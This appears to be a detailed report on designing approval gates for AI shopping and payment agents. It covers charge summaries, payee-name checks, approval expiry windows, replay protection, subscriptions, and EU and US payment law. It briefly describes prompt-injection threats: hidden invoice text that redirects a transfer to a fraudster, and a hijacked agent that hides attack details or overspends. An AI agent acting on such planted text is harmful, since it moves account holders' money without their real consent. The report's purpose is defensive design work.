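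The summary of an agent's purchase should start with the payee and the total on one line. It should then show any differences from the instruction, since these are the most likely reason to refuse, then any future charges, and then the items. The screen can hide the tax breakdown, product codes and the agent's explanation until the approver taps to see them.

The summary should collapse other fields only when they contain nothing unusual. For example, it can hide a thirty-day return policy and shorten a saved home address to a single word, but it should show "no returns" and display a new address in full. Fixed code in the wallet has to make these choices, because an agent under an attacker's control would hide any details that revealed the attack.

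The first line also has to show whether the amount is exact or a maximum. A charge of $131.01 fails if the approval was for exactly $131.00, whereas someone who approves a maximum of $150 doesn't yet know the final price. According to Link's help page, the requested amount is a maximum, and the final charge may be lower once the shop has calculated tax or shipping. A customer who sees only "Total: $131.00" could easily take it as exact. Apple has merchants mark each line on its payment sheet as final or pending. Its design guidelines suggest the words "Amount Pending" when the final cost is unknown, and require the sheet to show any preauthorised amount accurately.

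Link's rules give agents a reason to ask for too much, because a request that is too low leads to a failed payment or a second approval, while one that is too high usually goes through. An agent that asked for $160 to buy the $131 shoes would leave $29 that a dishonest shop could take, and the hold would tie up the full $160. If shipping is still unknown, the summary should give the expected and maximum charges, such as "Expected $131.00, at most $139.00", and the reason for the gap. A transfer to pay an invoice should always be for an exact amount.

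### A summary for the shoes

In this version, the user set a limit that the shipping charge has pushed the order over. The names and details are invented.

| On the screen | Source |
|---|---|
| Pay Example Store (example.com) exactly $131.00 US | Name from the wallet's records, total from the shop |
| $6.00 over your $125 limit | Fixed code |
| One payment, no later charges | Shop |
| 1 pair of trail running shoes, size 10, grey | Shop |
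| Shoes $120.00, shipping $11.00, no tax | Shop |
| Deliver to: Home, 14 Elm Street | Shop, compared with the wallet's saved addresses |
| Pay with: Visa ending 4242 | Wallet |
| Returns within 30 days; you pay the postage | Shop |
| You asked: "Buy trail running shoes, size 10, up to $125" | Your message |
| Assistant's note, not checked: "Cheapest of three similar pairs" | Agent |

The summary could collapse the price breakdown, the returns line and the assistant's note, but the $6 line has to stay near the top. The code can calculate that figure only if the software recorded $125 as a limit when the user typed the message. Showing the user's original wording lets the approver check that the software recorded the limit correctly.

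### Checking the payee's name on a transfer

The payee is the most important field for the $2,000 transfer. The name alone is weak evidence of who will receive the money, because the bank sends it to an account number. Payee-name checks compare the name with the account number.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer such a check free of charge since 9 October 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains how it works. When the payer starts a transfer, their bank asks the payee's bank whether the name fits the account. The answer is a match, a close match, no match, or "verification not possible". After a close match, the payer sees the name the payee's bank holds. The payer can continue after any result, but the money still goes to the account number they entered.

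This would expose the simplest version of the invoice attack, in which hidden text replaces the contractor's account number with a fraudster's but leaves her name in place. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* presents the check as a defence against this kind of swap.

A more careful attacker could get past the name check. The payer provides both the name and the account number that the banks compare, as Kirchmann explains in *Verification of Payee*, and when an agent prepares the transfer, the agent provides both. If the hidden text supplied the fraudster's own name along with the account number, the two would match. The approver therefore needs to see the name as well as the result of the check, and the bank should compare the account with those that received earlier payments to the same contractor.

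False alarms are another weakness. *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from Luxembourg's banking association ABBL, gives early figures showing a full match in 60% of checks, a close match in 19%, no match in 14% and no verification in 7%. Fraud can explain at most a small part of the 14%, so most mismatches presumably come from things such as trading names and spelling. A payer who has dismissed several harmless warnings may also dismiss a real one.

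Even so, many people credit the checks with stopping mistakes. Latvijas Banka's service processed 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and the end of February 2026. In a survey that February, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. The survey answers are self-reported and don't separate fraud from typing errors.

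Similar name checks are widely used elsewhere. British organisations were making more than 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025, according to *Pay UK publishes 2025 annual report*. Australians used their version more than 150 million times in its first year, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026). According to a report by the trade body UK Finance, cited by RedCompass Labs, name checks and on-screen warnings had helped reduce fraud by redirected payments to a record low. Total fraud losses in the UK still rose by 4% in 2025, to £1.28 billion, because a name check does little when the victim has chosen to pay the fraudster.

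The contractor's payment is in dollars, and the US check works differently. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification* lets a bank compare a name with a routing and account number before it sends a payment, initially using 12 months of past transactions. The Federal Reserve plans to extend the tool to FedNow, its instant-payment service, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Readies Cross-Border and Payment Request Pilots*. RedCompass Labs points out that an account receiving its first payment has no history to search. Fraudsters often use new accounts, so the US check may return nothing when the approver most needs an answer.

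The model summary assumes that this has happened.

| On the screen | Source |
|---|---|
| Send exactly $2,000.00 US to Marta Reyes | Amount and name from the agent, repeated by the bank |
| New account: your last payment to Marta Reyes went to an account ending 0937 | Bank's payment history |
| Name check: no result for this account | Bank |
| To: account ending 6621 at Example Bank | Number from the agent, bank's name from the routing number |
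| One payment; you may not be able to get it back | Bank |
| From: checking account ending 3310, no fee | Bank |
| You asked: "Pay Marta's invoice for the bathroom" | Your message |
| Assistant's note, not checked: "Invoice 118, for tiling, due today" | Agent |

Nothing in this summary confirms that the account belongs to Marta Reyes, and the screen should make that obvious. It shouldn't mark a missing result with a green tick or a reassuring grey, which would make it look like a pass. The bank could also suggest calling her on a number the payer already had, because an attacker who changed the account number on the invoice could have changed the phone number too.

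### Subscriptions, downgrades and cancellations

A subscription summary has to cover future payments. In a sample subscription request in Stripe's documentation, the context mentions "a subscription from the checkout page the agent inspected", and the only amount is a total of $35. The customer can't tell whether that pays for a month or a year, or what happens afterwards. This is only sample code, but a real agent could send the same request, and Link's list of total types doesn't include one for renewals.

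Apple's payment sheet is better because it lets a merchant give the dates of the first and last payments, the interval between payments and, for a free trial, the date on which the charge begins. In one of Apple's examples, a customer pays $20 every six months from 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2024. That is five payments totalling $100, which the customer could not work out from a screen showing only "$20".

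Apple's *Subscriptions and donations*, from the same older guidelines, asks merchants to explain the billing frequency before the payment sheet appears and to use the total line for the amount due now. With a free trial, that line would show zero, which is accurate but the wrong thing for an agent's customer to see first. The model summary therefore starts with the first real charge.

| On the screen | Source |
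|---|---|
| Pay Example TV $120.00 US on 21 October 2026, then $120.00 every year until you cancel | Provider |
| Nothing to pay today; your free trial ends on 21 October | Provider |
| Yearly cost: $120.00, tax included | Provider |
| To avoid the first charge, cancel by 20 October | Provider |
| How to cancel: Account, then Plan, then Cancel | Provider |
| After the first charge: no refund for unused months | Provider |
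| Pay with: Visa ending 4242, already on file | Provider |
| You asked: "Keep the TV service after the trial, on the yearly plan" | Your message |
| Assistant's note, not checked: "Paying monthly would cost $144 a year" | Agent |

The yearly cost is useful for comparing plans with different billing intervals, though it adds nothing on an annual plan. It shouldn't replace the amount of each charge. 9to5Mac's *Apple revamps documentation for app subscriptions* says Apple's rules require the amount customers pay each period to be more prominent than yearly conversions. A monthly plan would show "$12.00 a month" first and "$144.00 a year" below it. If the first year is discounted, the summary needs both prices and the date of the increase. The law may also require some of these lines.

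The provider should supply the terms, but if it already has the card on file, the gate may have only the settings page to work from. If fixed code can't read the provider's terms, the agent has to extract them, and the summary should mark them as unchecked.

Downgrades need a summary too, even though they save money, because they can remove storage, users or a price that the provider no longer offers. Apple advises merchants to show the payment sheet only when a change costs more, which makes sense if the sheet's purpose is to authorise a charge. The summary for a downgrade should list what the account holder will lose, the new price, the date the change takes effect, and whether they get credit for time already paid for.

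For a cancellation, the approver should see the last day of access, any refund or termination fee, what will happen to saved files, and whether they could rejoin at the same price. The summary should also name any other services in the same bundle that would end. The amount due is often zero, so a gate triggered only by charges would let a misled agent cancel a phone line or an insurance policy without approval.

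## Expiry: how long an approval should last

A signature on one exact order doesn't expire by itself. If an account holder approves a $131 pair of shoes on Monday and the agent is slow to pay, the signature is still valid on Friday, when she may already have bought a pair elsewhere. A gate therefore needs four separate time limits to end approvals properly.

### The four time limits

| Limit | What it measures | Why it exists | What happens when it runs out |
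|---|---|---|---|
| Answer window | From the request to the approver's response | The details on the screen get older, and the agent can't wait forever | The request dies and no money moves |
| Use window | From the approval to the agent's payment | The approver agreed to buy now, not next week | The agent has to ask again |
| Life of the payment credential | From the issue of a card number or token until it stops working | A leaked number should soon be worthless | The shop's charge fails |
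| Life of a standing permission | From the approval to the last payment the agent may make under it | People forget what they have allowed | The agent has to ask for a new permission |

A wallet often enforces the use window by letting the card number expire, so the two limits often coincide. They differ when a permission lasts for weeks but each credential issued under it lasts for minutes.

An approval can go unnoticed if the agent stops checking before the customer's time to respond runs out. Link's help page lists that time as 30 minutes in one answer and 10 minutes in another. The shorter figure may be how long the agent waits. According to Stripe's documentation, the command that checks for a response stops after 600 seconds by default, which is shorter than the 30-minute approval window. A customer who approves after 20 minutes could have $131 on hold for an agent that has stopped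 checking. The open request may also block the agent from making another until it ends. An agent should keep checking for the whole window, or cancel the request when it stops.

### Reasons to keep the limits short

Binding already catches most changes in price and terms, but it can't detect changes outside the order. For example, the account holder may have found her old shoes, or the contractor may have phoned to say that he hasn't finished the job. Only the account holder knows these things, and a short limit makes the agent ask her again.

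An individual's draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, makes a related criticism of Verifiable Intent. Verifiable Intent's limits control what an agent may buy and how it may pay, but they don't make the purchase depend on conditions at the time the agent acts.

Short limits also give a thief less time to use a stolen credential. A card number that expires after 12 hours works 48 times as long as one that expires after 15 minutes. This matters most when the agent never completes the purchase, because a single-use number stops working once the agent has paid with it.

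The last reason is replay, in which somebody copies a valid approval, perhaps from a software log, and submits it again. An expired approval fails even if the payment service has no record of its earlier use.

### How quickly approvals go out of date

Suppose that changes that would make the account holder refuse a purchase happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that nothing has changed after t hours is e^(−λt), so the chance that the approval is out of date is:

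**1 − e^(−λt)**

This example assumes λ is 0.02, or about 2% an hour. A short answer window reduces the risk but also cuts off people who would have responded. If half of users answer within 4 minutes and answer times follow an exponential distribution, the share who have answered after m minutes is 1 − 2^(−m/4).

| Time since the request | Chance it is out of date | Users who have answered |
|---|---|---|
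| 2 minutes | 0.07% | 29% |
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 82% |
| 15 minutes | 0.5% | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 1% | Over 99% |
| 12 hours | 21% | Nearly all |

Both rates are illustrative, but they show that extending the answer window within the first half hour adds far more answers than out-of-date approvals. Going from 10 to 30 minutes picks up another 17 answers per 100 requests. Those answers arrive about 15 minutes after the request on average, when 0.5% of requests are out of date. If all of those answers were a yes, the longer window would add roughly one out-of-date approval per 1,200 requests.

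The actual rate at which approvals go out of date depends on the purchase. Concert tickets can sell out in minutes, while a contractor's invoice may stay correct for weeks. At 0.1% an hour, only 1.2% of approvals would be out of date after 12 hours.

The exponential assumption probably overstates how many answers a short window gets, because some people are asleep or in a meeting when the request arrives. Suppose one request in five reaches somebody like that, and half of those people answer within three hours. A 30-minute window then gets about 82% of answers. Getting 95% would take a six-hour window, and by then 11% of requests would be out of date. It is better to let the request expire and give the account holder a button to request a new one with the current price.

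### Setting the two windows separately

The answer window should be longer than the use window because the approver may be driving or cooking, while the agent is already at the checkout with the address filled in. Thirty minutes to answer and 10 minutes to pay would be a reasonable starting point for an ordinary card purchase. Even if the approver and the agent both used all their time, the chance of an out-of-date approval would be 1.3%.

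A single time limit covering both approval and payment works worse than separate limits. If that limit were 12 hours, the figure could reach 21%. If it were 10 minutes, 18% of users would miss the deadline, and a user who approved after nine minutes would leave the agent one minute to pay. The agent's time to pay should therefore start when the user approves.

The wallet can also fetch the current price when the approver opens the request, so a delay in opening it matters less. The $2,000 transfer needs no use window, because the bank is holding the payment and can send it as soon as the account holder approves.

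Short use windows also have a drawback. If the shop's website goes down for 20 minutes, the agent has to ask again, and every extra request adds to approval fatigue. A wallet could reduce this by setting longer windows for shops where agents often get delayed.

### The limits that companies publish

Link's card lasts much longer than a checkout should take. In Stripe's example, it stops working 12 hours after the agent creates the request, even though the expiry date the agent enters at checkout is June 2029. Stripe's documentation doesn't state the 12-hour limit as a rule. The agent can also set an expiry time for a request. Fixed code should cap that time, because an agent under an attacker's control would choose a late one. Link's pay token, which a shop may accept instead of a card number, lasts up to 30 minutes.

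When a user signs limits in advance, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, without setting a specific duration. The example permission in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lasts one hour, and the agent signs the final payment 13 seconds after it begins. But the expiry field is optional, so a developer can leave it out and create an approval with no end date of its own.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the overview published with the draft specification, gives about 15 minutes for an order the user has approved in person. Limits set in advance last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on each purchase under those limits is valid for about 5 minutes. The credential that links the user to a card lasts about a year, but it can't pay for anything without the shorter-lived signatures.

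The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires an expiry time, but neither OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* nor the protocol's *Delegate payment* gives a maximum or default length. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets the expiry and the maximum charge based on what the user has chosen to buy.

Stripe's shared payment token was the first product compatible with the protocol, but Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* makes the expiry optional. Its example token lasts 24 hours. Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* reports that OpenAI has since discontinued Instant Checkout, its ChatGPT shopping feature, after low adoption. The protocol is still used as payment infrastructure, according to *ACP*, a reference page from the website-testing company Lumar.

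| System | Answer window | Use window or life of the credential | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 30 minutes (10 in one help answer) | Card: 12 hours in the example; pay token: up to 30 minutes | None: each purchase needs approval |
| AP2 | No figure | Expiry optional, no figure | Shortest that the task allows; 1 hour in the example |
| Verifiable Intent | No figure | About 15 minutes with the user present; about 5 minutes for the agent's signature | 24 hours to 30 days |
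| Agentic Commerce Protocol | No figure | Expiry required, no maximum | Not supported |
| Stripe's shared payment token | No figure | Expiry optional; 24 hours in the example | Spending limit can reset at intervals |

Verifiable Intent comes closest to the windows suggested above. It sets one time limit for a single purchase and another for the permission, and keeps the purchase limit short. Link allows a sensible amount of time to answer, but it could make its card expire in well under an hour for most purchases.

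### Single use, caps, revocation and retry keys

An agent stuck in a loop could place the $131 order five times in fifteen minutes and spend $655, so an approval also has to stop working after one payment. The Agentic Commerce Protocol currently supports only one-time tokens, and it ties each one to a single merchant and checkout session.

An amount cap limits what a thief or a faulty agent can take while the approval is valid. It should apply to the total the shop charges, since a shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each separately. Stripe's token sets a maximum for the total captured and records how much the seller has captured so far. Stripe also limits what Link's customers can spend across separate approvals, with caps per transaction, per day and over thirty days.

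An account holder who notices a mistake a minute after approving a payment should be able to revoke the approval instead of waiting for it to expire. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent can revoke a shared payment token at any time, and Stripe notifies both the agent and the seller. The account holder also needs a control that works without the agent, in case the agent is the problem. Link's app, for example, has a button that disconnects an agent and expires all its requests and cards. Revocation has to come before the payment. In Link, a payment already marked as submitted will still go through.

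A retry key (the idempotency key introduced earlier) guards against duplicate payments that single-use cards don't prevent. If an agent loses its connection and repeats a request without the original key, the account holder may approve both requests, leaving the agent with two single-use cards and able to pay twice.

A key must also stay attached to the same purchase. In OpenAI's specification, a repeated key with different details produces a conflict error, so an agent can't reuse the key from a $131 order for a $160 one. But the Agentic Commerce Protocol lists the key as optional. It would be safer to require the key and have fixed code generate it when the user asks for the purchase, so that the agent can't mistakenly create a new one for each attempt.

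### A test of replay checks for AP2

A payment service can check an approval's signature and expiry without recording whether anyone has already used it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) simulated this case in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They wrote a verification service in Python and tested it with a mock merchant and simulated agents that retried requests and worked in parallel.

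Their baseline service checked only signatures and expiry, which was all they understood AP2 to require. The full version added two checks. One compared a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope with the hash in the approval. The other looked for a nonce, a number unique to each approval, and rejected repeats.

The attacks either repeated an approval for the same purchase or redirected it to another task or merchant. The baseline stopped none of them. The full version stopped them all and, in a test with 5,000 requests, refused no legitimate ones. The nonce check alone caught only repeated approvals, and the hash comparison alone caught only redirected ones.

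These perfect scores are unsurprising, because the baseline had no check that could have stopped the attacks and the full version had one for each type. The verification delay is more informative. It was about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. Lan and colleagues attribute about 2.5 milliseconds of this to checking the signature, which the baseline also has to do. The two extra checks add only about 1.2 milliseconds, which no shopper would notice.

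The study also gives a practical reason for short use windows. A service has to store each nonce until the approval expires, because if it deletes the nonce sooner, somebody can replay the approval. The memory test ran for 10 seconds and peaked at about 12 megabytes, or 120 bytes for each of 100,000 approvals. At the same rate, a 60-second window would need about 72 megabytes and a 12-hour window about 52 gigabytes. A large payment company could store either amount, but a shorter list of nonces is easier to keep consistent across many servers.

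Some of the gap between the two services may have closed since the study, which predates AP2 version 0.2 and its rules on order checks and overlapping orders. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their checks stops an agent that prompt injection has tricked into getting a valid approval for the wrong purchase.

### Late capture and pre-orders

Many shops authorise a card when the customer orders and capture the payment (take the money) when they send the goods. Link gives merchants up to seven days to capture a payment, after which the authorisation expires and the customer pays nothing. If a 10-minute use window applied to the capture, these shops would lose the sale whenever they sent the goods the next day.

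The window should therefore apply only to the authorisation. By the time of capture, the shop has accepted the order and its terms are fixed, so the formula for out-of-date approvals is no longer very useful. If the account holder changes her mind, she can cancel the order or return the shoes. The cap must still apply to the capture, and the charge summary should show that the money may leave the account up to a week later.

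The seven-day limit is too short for many pre-orders. Suppose an agent reserves a $499 games console that ships in ten weeks, and the shop doesn't charge until then. Verifiable Intent's longest permission would also expire too soon. AP2 can handle the delay because it lets a user limit a payment to a range of dates, such as any day in December, as well as to a fixed payee and a maximum amount.

Asking the account holder again when the console is ready would usually be better than getting her permission in advance. Answering takes her a few seconds, and she can back out if she has found one elsewhere. She might miss the request and lose her place, but because the shop has reserved the item and fixed the price, she can have several days to answer. Advance permission makes more sense if the shop won't wait.

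### Price watches

An account holder might ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100 in the next two weeks. The agent can get approval for the purchase in advance, or it can watch the price and ask for approval when it drops below $100.

The choice depends mainly on how long the offer will last. If a sale runs for a day, nearly everyone will have time to answer, so the agent should ask. If tickets sell out in two minutes, only 29% of users would answer in time under the assumptions above, and a permission granted in advance is the only practical way to buy them.

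When a permission is necessary, the user's deadline should set its length. Fixed code can check the price at the moment of purchase, but the user may change their mind before then. If users change their minds at a rate of 0.1% an hour, 29% will no longer want the shoes after two weeks. A message halfway through, with a cancel button, would help those who have forgotten about the permission. The permission should also end with the first purchase, or the agent might buy another pair each time the price drops.

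### How long permission for renewals should last

An approval for a subscription has to cover later charges, or the service stops. Asking the user before every charge would be tiresome. Ten monthly subscriptions would produce 120 requests a year, compared with ten if each approval lasted a year.

A year is a reasonable maximum for a subscription approval. For a monthly plan, that covers up to twelve charges at the approved price. For the $120 annual streaming plan, it covers only the charge on 21 October 2026, and the assistant should request approval again a couple of weeks before the next renewal. An annual charge is large and easy to forget, so the user should approve each one.

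AP2's first version had no standard procedures for subscriptions and left them to later releases. The current version can express most of these limits, and its example allows one payment a month for up to twelve months. However, someone has to count the payments to enforce such limits. Farigate, a small company whose software checks AP2 approvals, records the budget and frequency limits as evidence but doesn't enforce them yet. AP2's frequency check also counts earlier presentations of an approval. Read literally, this rule could let a declined attempt use up the month's payment.

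Stripe's *Class*, a reference page for one of the company's code libraries, describes tokens whose spending limit resets at regular intervals. A $12 limit that resets every month suits a $12 monthly subscription. But without an end date, the limit keeps resetting indefinitely, and cryptocurrency users have lost money through open-ended permissions of this kind.

When an agent renews a subscription, it should always compare the new price with the last price that the account holder personally approved. Subscription Insider gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to renew software subscriptions unless the price goes up by more than 10%. If the agent compares each price with the previous year's, a provider could raise a $120 plan by 10% a year and reach $193 after five increases without triggering an approval request.

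Letting a permission expire doesn't necessarily cancel the subscription. *Shared payment tokens*, part of the documentation for the billing system Lago, explains that Stripe rejects a charge to an expired token. Lago then treats the charge as an ordinary failed payment and pursues the customer for the money. If the customer also has a card saved with Stripe, Lago charges the card instead of the token. The account holder might think the subscription ended with the permission until they see a charge on their bank statement.

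The agent therefore needs instructions for when the user doesn't answer a renewal request, and the best time to ask for them is at the first approval. Most people would probably choose to cancel a streaming service. For a phone line or an insurance policy, where a gap in service could cost far more than one renewal, it is safer to renew once at the same price and ask again.

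## What payment law requires and who bears the loss

European law has required a kind of approval gate for online payments since September 2019. United States law leaves most gates to companies and focuses on who bears any loss. Indian law requires closer checks on renewals than either. Lawmakers wrote the current rules for people making their own payments, so how they apply to agents is often a matter of lawyers' interpretation rather than settled law.

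### Two factors and a code for one payment

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details of the European Union's requirement for strong customer authentication, which binds banks, card issuers and other payment providers. To start an electronic payment, the payer has to supply at least two elements from the categories of knowledge, possession and inherence, such as a password and a fingerprint. The elements must be independent, so that a thief who breaks one is no closer to breaking the other. If both depend on the same phone or laptop, the provider has to keep them in separate secure environments and check that nobody has altered the software.

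A successful check produces a code that the provider may accept only once. For an online payment, the code must also be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and changing either invalidates it. This requirement, called dynamic linking, is a legal version of binding. The provider must also make the payer aware of the amount and payee and protect the integrity of what the screen displays, which comes close to requiring a trusted display. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out the UK version in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

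The code doesn't have to identify the goods. It can also cover a batch of payments if it matches their total and the payees the payer specified. An agent could collect a week's orders and ask the payer for one fingerprint, but it couldn't add another shop afterwards.

### Exemptions that an agent could use

Providers may skip strong authentication for some payments. They never have to, so an agent can't count on an exemption.

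| Exemption | Conditions | Possible use by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | No more than €30; since the last authentication, earlier online payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five | Bus tickets and other small purchases |
| Low measured fraud | No more than €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate, and no warning signs | Much ordinary shopping |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the payee on a list held by their bank | Repeat orders from a chosen shop |
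| Recurring payment | Same payee and same amount; the payer authenticates when the series starts or changes | Renewals at a fixed price |
| Own accounts | Both accounts belong to the same person at the same bank | Moving money into savings |

The low-value exemption roughly caps what a misled agent can spend without new authentication. Read literally, the rules let an agent that spends €30 at a time make four payments, or €120, before a bank that limits the total amount has to authenticate the payer again. If the bank limits the number of payments instead, the agent could make six, or €180.

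Under the fraud exemption, a provider with a lower fraud rate over the previous 90 days may exempt larger payments.

| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

If the shoes cost €131, the provider needs a card fraud rate of 0.06% or less to use the exemption. It also has to check each payment for warning signs, including unusual spending, an abnormal location and unfamiliar software or devices. An agent that shops from a server in another country could easily trigger one of these. An agent working in the account holder's own browser might look just like the account holder, which would make the exemption easier to use but the check less useful.

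A €2,000 transfer to the contractor is too large for either of those exemptions, so the bank could skip authentication only if he were on the trusted list. That exemption suits an agent that reorders from one shop, but it has no maximum amount, so the wallet has to set the budget. The payer must pass strong authentication to add anybody to the list, so an agent can't add a fraudster without the payer's knowledge.

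Tilbury, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, sees three ways for agents to comply with the current rules. The agent could use a token created when the consumer first authenticated, the consumer could authenticate once when signing up for the agent's service, or the consumer could put shops on the trusted list.

The last of these follows directly from the legal text. The other two are harder to reconcile with dynamic linking, because a consumer who authenticates in January can't have agreed to the amount and payee of a purchase the agent chooses in March. Those two seem to need an exemption as well, or a charge that the merchant starts. AP2's direct mode, in which the user signs a finished order, fits the European rule much better than its autonomous mode does.

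### Charges that the merchant starts

The 2018 rules don't mention charges started by the merchant, such as a streaming service billing a saved card. The underlying law, the second Payment Services Directive, requires strong authentication when the payer starts a payment, and the industry treats charges started by the merchant as outside that requirement.

The planned Payment Services Regulation would make this explicit. Under the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) published in April, charges started by the payee would need no strong authentication if the payer is not involved. The payer would have to authenticate when giving the merchant permission online if a payment provider takes part in setting up that permission. A similar rule would cover recurring bank transfers, including those of varying amounts, if the payer agreed to the conditions and authenticated at the start.

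An agent that picks a pair of shoes and presses the order button is acting for the payer, so the shop can't safely call the payment merchant-initiated. The Council's text also warns against misusing the category to avoid authentication. A subscription fits the category better. Under European authentication rules, once the account holder has authenticated and agreed to the annual streaming plan, the provider can usually charge the card each year without another check.

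### Where the new Regulation stands

The Payment Services Regulation isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee has since backed the text by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). Parliament could still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members.

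Most of the Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, The Paypers expects the main refund rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, banks must follow the current rules.

The authentication articles in the April text cover payers, payees and payment providers, as the current rules do, and have no separate category for AI agents. Several provisions would still affect agents. A consumer would have to pass strong authentication to create a card token online or raise a spending limit. If a wallet company checked a fingerprint on a bank's behalf, the bank would need an outsourcing agreement with that company, so an approval inside an agent's wallet wouldn't automatically count as the bank's own check.

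The European Banking Authority would have a year after the Regulation enters into force to propose new standards for authentication and its exemptions. It could base exemptions on the fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. Those standards are the obvious place to settle how an agent's spending budget fits with an authentication code tied to a single amount and payee.

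UK policy is also under review. Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists a consultation on modernising payment services and the Mills Review on AI among recent developments. Tilbury found no guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads an instruction. He says the merchant, the payment provider, the model's developer and the business that deploys the agent might share the loss, and he recommends that they divide it by contract. This would help them more than it would help a consumer who had no part in negotiating the terms.

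### When a European bank has to refund

Under both the current directive and the new Regulation, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose that protection through fraud or gross negligence. The Council of the EU describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping the credentials openly beside the card they unlock. A court would also consider how sophisticated the fraud was, what the customer did to protect the credentials and whether the bank gave specific warnings.

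Giving an agent both a banking password and access to the inbox that receives the codes might look careless by that standard, but would look less so if the bank promoted the agent or the attack was new. The Council's text encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines on gross negligence, because courts in different countries interpret the term very differently.

The new Regulation would also give consumers a refund when a fraudster pretends to be their bank. This probably wouldn't help with the contractor's altered invoice, because that fraudster pretends to be the contractor and deceives the agent. Another provision might help, because the April text would require a bank to refund the payer if the bank couldn't show that both banks had monitored the transaction for fraud. A bank that did monitor the transaction could still refuse a refund.

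### Regulation E and transfers by agents

In the United States, the consumer's legal protection depends heavily on how the agent paid. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts. A transfer counts as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

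There is an exception if the consumer gave somebody a card, password or other means of access. That person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the permission has ended. The regulation's official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, so the consumer is fully liable for those transfers.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI. If a consumer gives an agent payment credentials, Goodwin expects the law to presume that the agent's transfers are authorised, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. The firm calls the legal position between users and their banks largely settled.

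That is well established for human helpers but less certain for software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so a consumer could argue that a program is neither. The bank could reply that the company behind the program is an organisation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. It is also unclear who bears the loss when an outsider takes control of an agent through prompt injection, because the consumer gave access to the agent, not to the attacker.

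The wallet's design may affect how much access a consumer has legally given the agent. Sharing a bank password gives access to the whole account, but a consumer who approves a single-use number for $131 can argue that they gave access to only that amount. No court appears to have had to decide this, and a number that can't be charged more than $131 would usually prevent the dispute anyway.

Disconnecting an agent in a wallet's app may stop new requests, but the exception in Regulation E refers to notice to the bank. An account holder who has shared bank credentials should therefore also contact the bank and change the password.

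Different rules apply to wire transfers and commercial payment orders, which include some of the largest payments. State law governs these through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A $2,000 contractor payment sent by wire could therefore be harder to recover than the same sum sent by a method that Regulation E covers.

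### How credit cards differ

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, treats a credit card payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the account holder's conduct leads others to believe that someone has permission to act. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, since the shop sees only an agent with a working card.

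Consumers are typically liable for no more than $50 of an unauthorised credit card payment and up to $500 of an unauthorised debit card payment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Card networks' zero-liability policies often reduce both amounts to zero. The issuer may then recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorised the payment.

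Consumers can also dispute an authorised credit card charge for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin predicts that people who merely dislike an agent's choice will claim one of these grounds, and that merchants will bear the loss in practice. An account holder who worries about an agent's mistakes therefore has a good reason to give it a credit card instead of a debit card.

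Visa's network rules also require companies that run payment agents to register, authenticate users' instructions, enforce limits that match the authority each user delegated and keep records. Compliance helps these companies avoid network fines, but a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

US law is least settled on disputes between users and those companies. Payment statutes don't resolve them, so courts would have to look at the contract and the common law of agency. A user can give express authority ("two tickets for Saturday, up to $400 each") or implied authority, as when a request for the usual grocery order leaves the agent some discretion. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was an obvious, if unstated, condition.

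### What US law requires before a recurring charge

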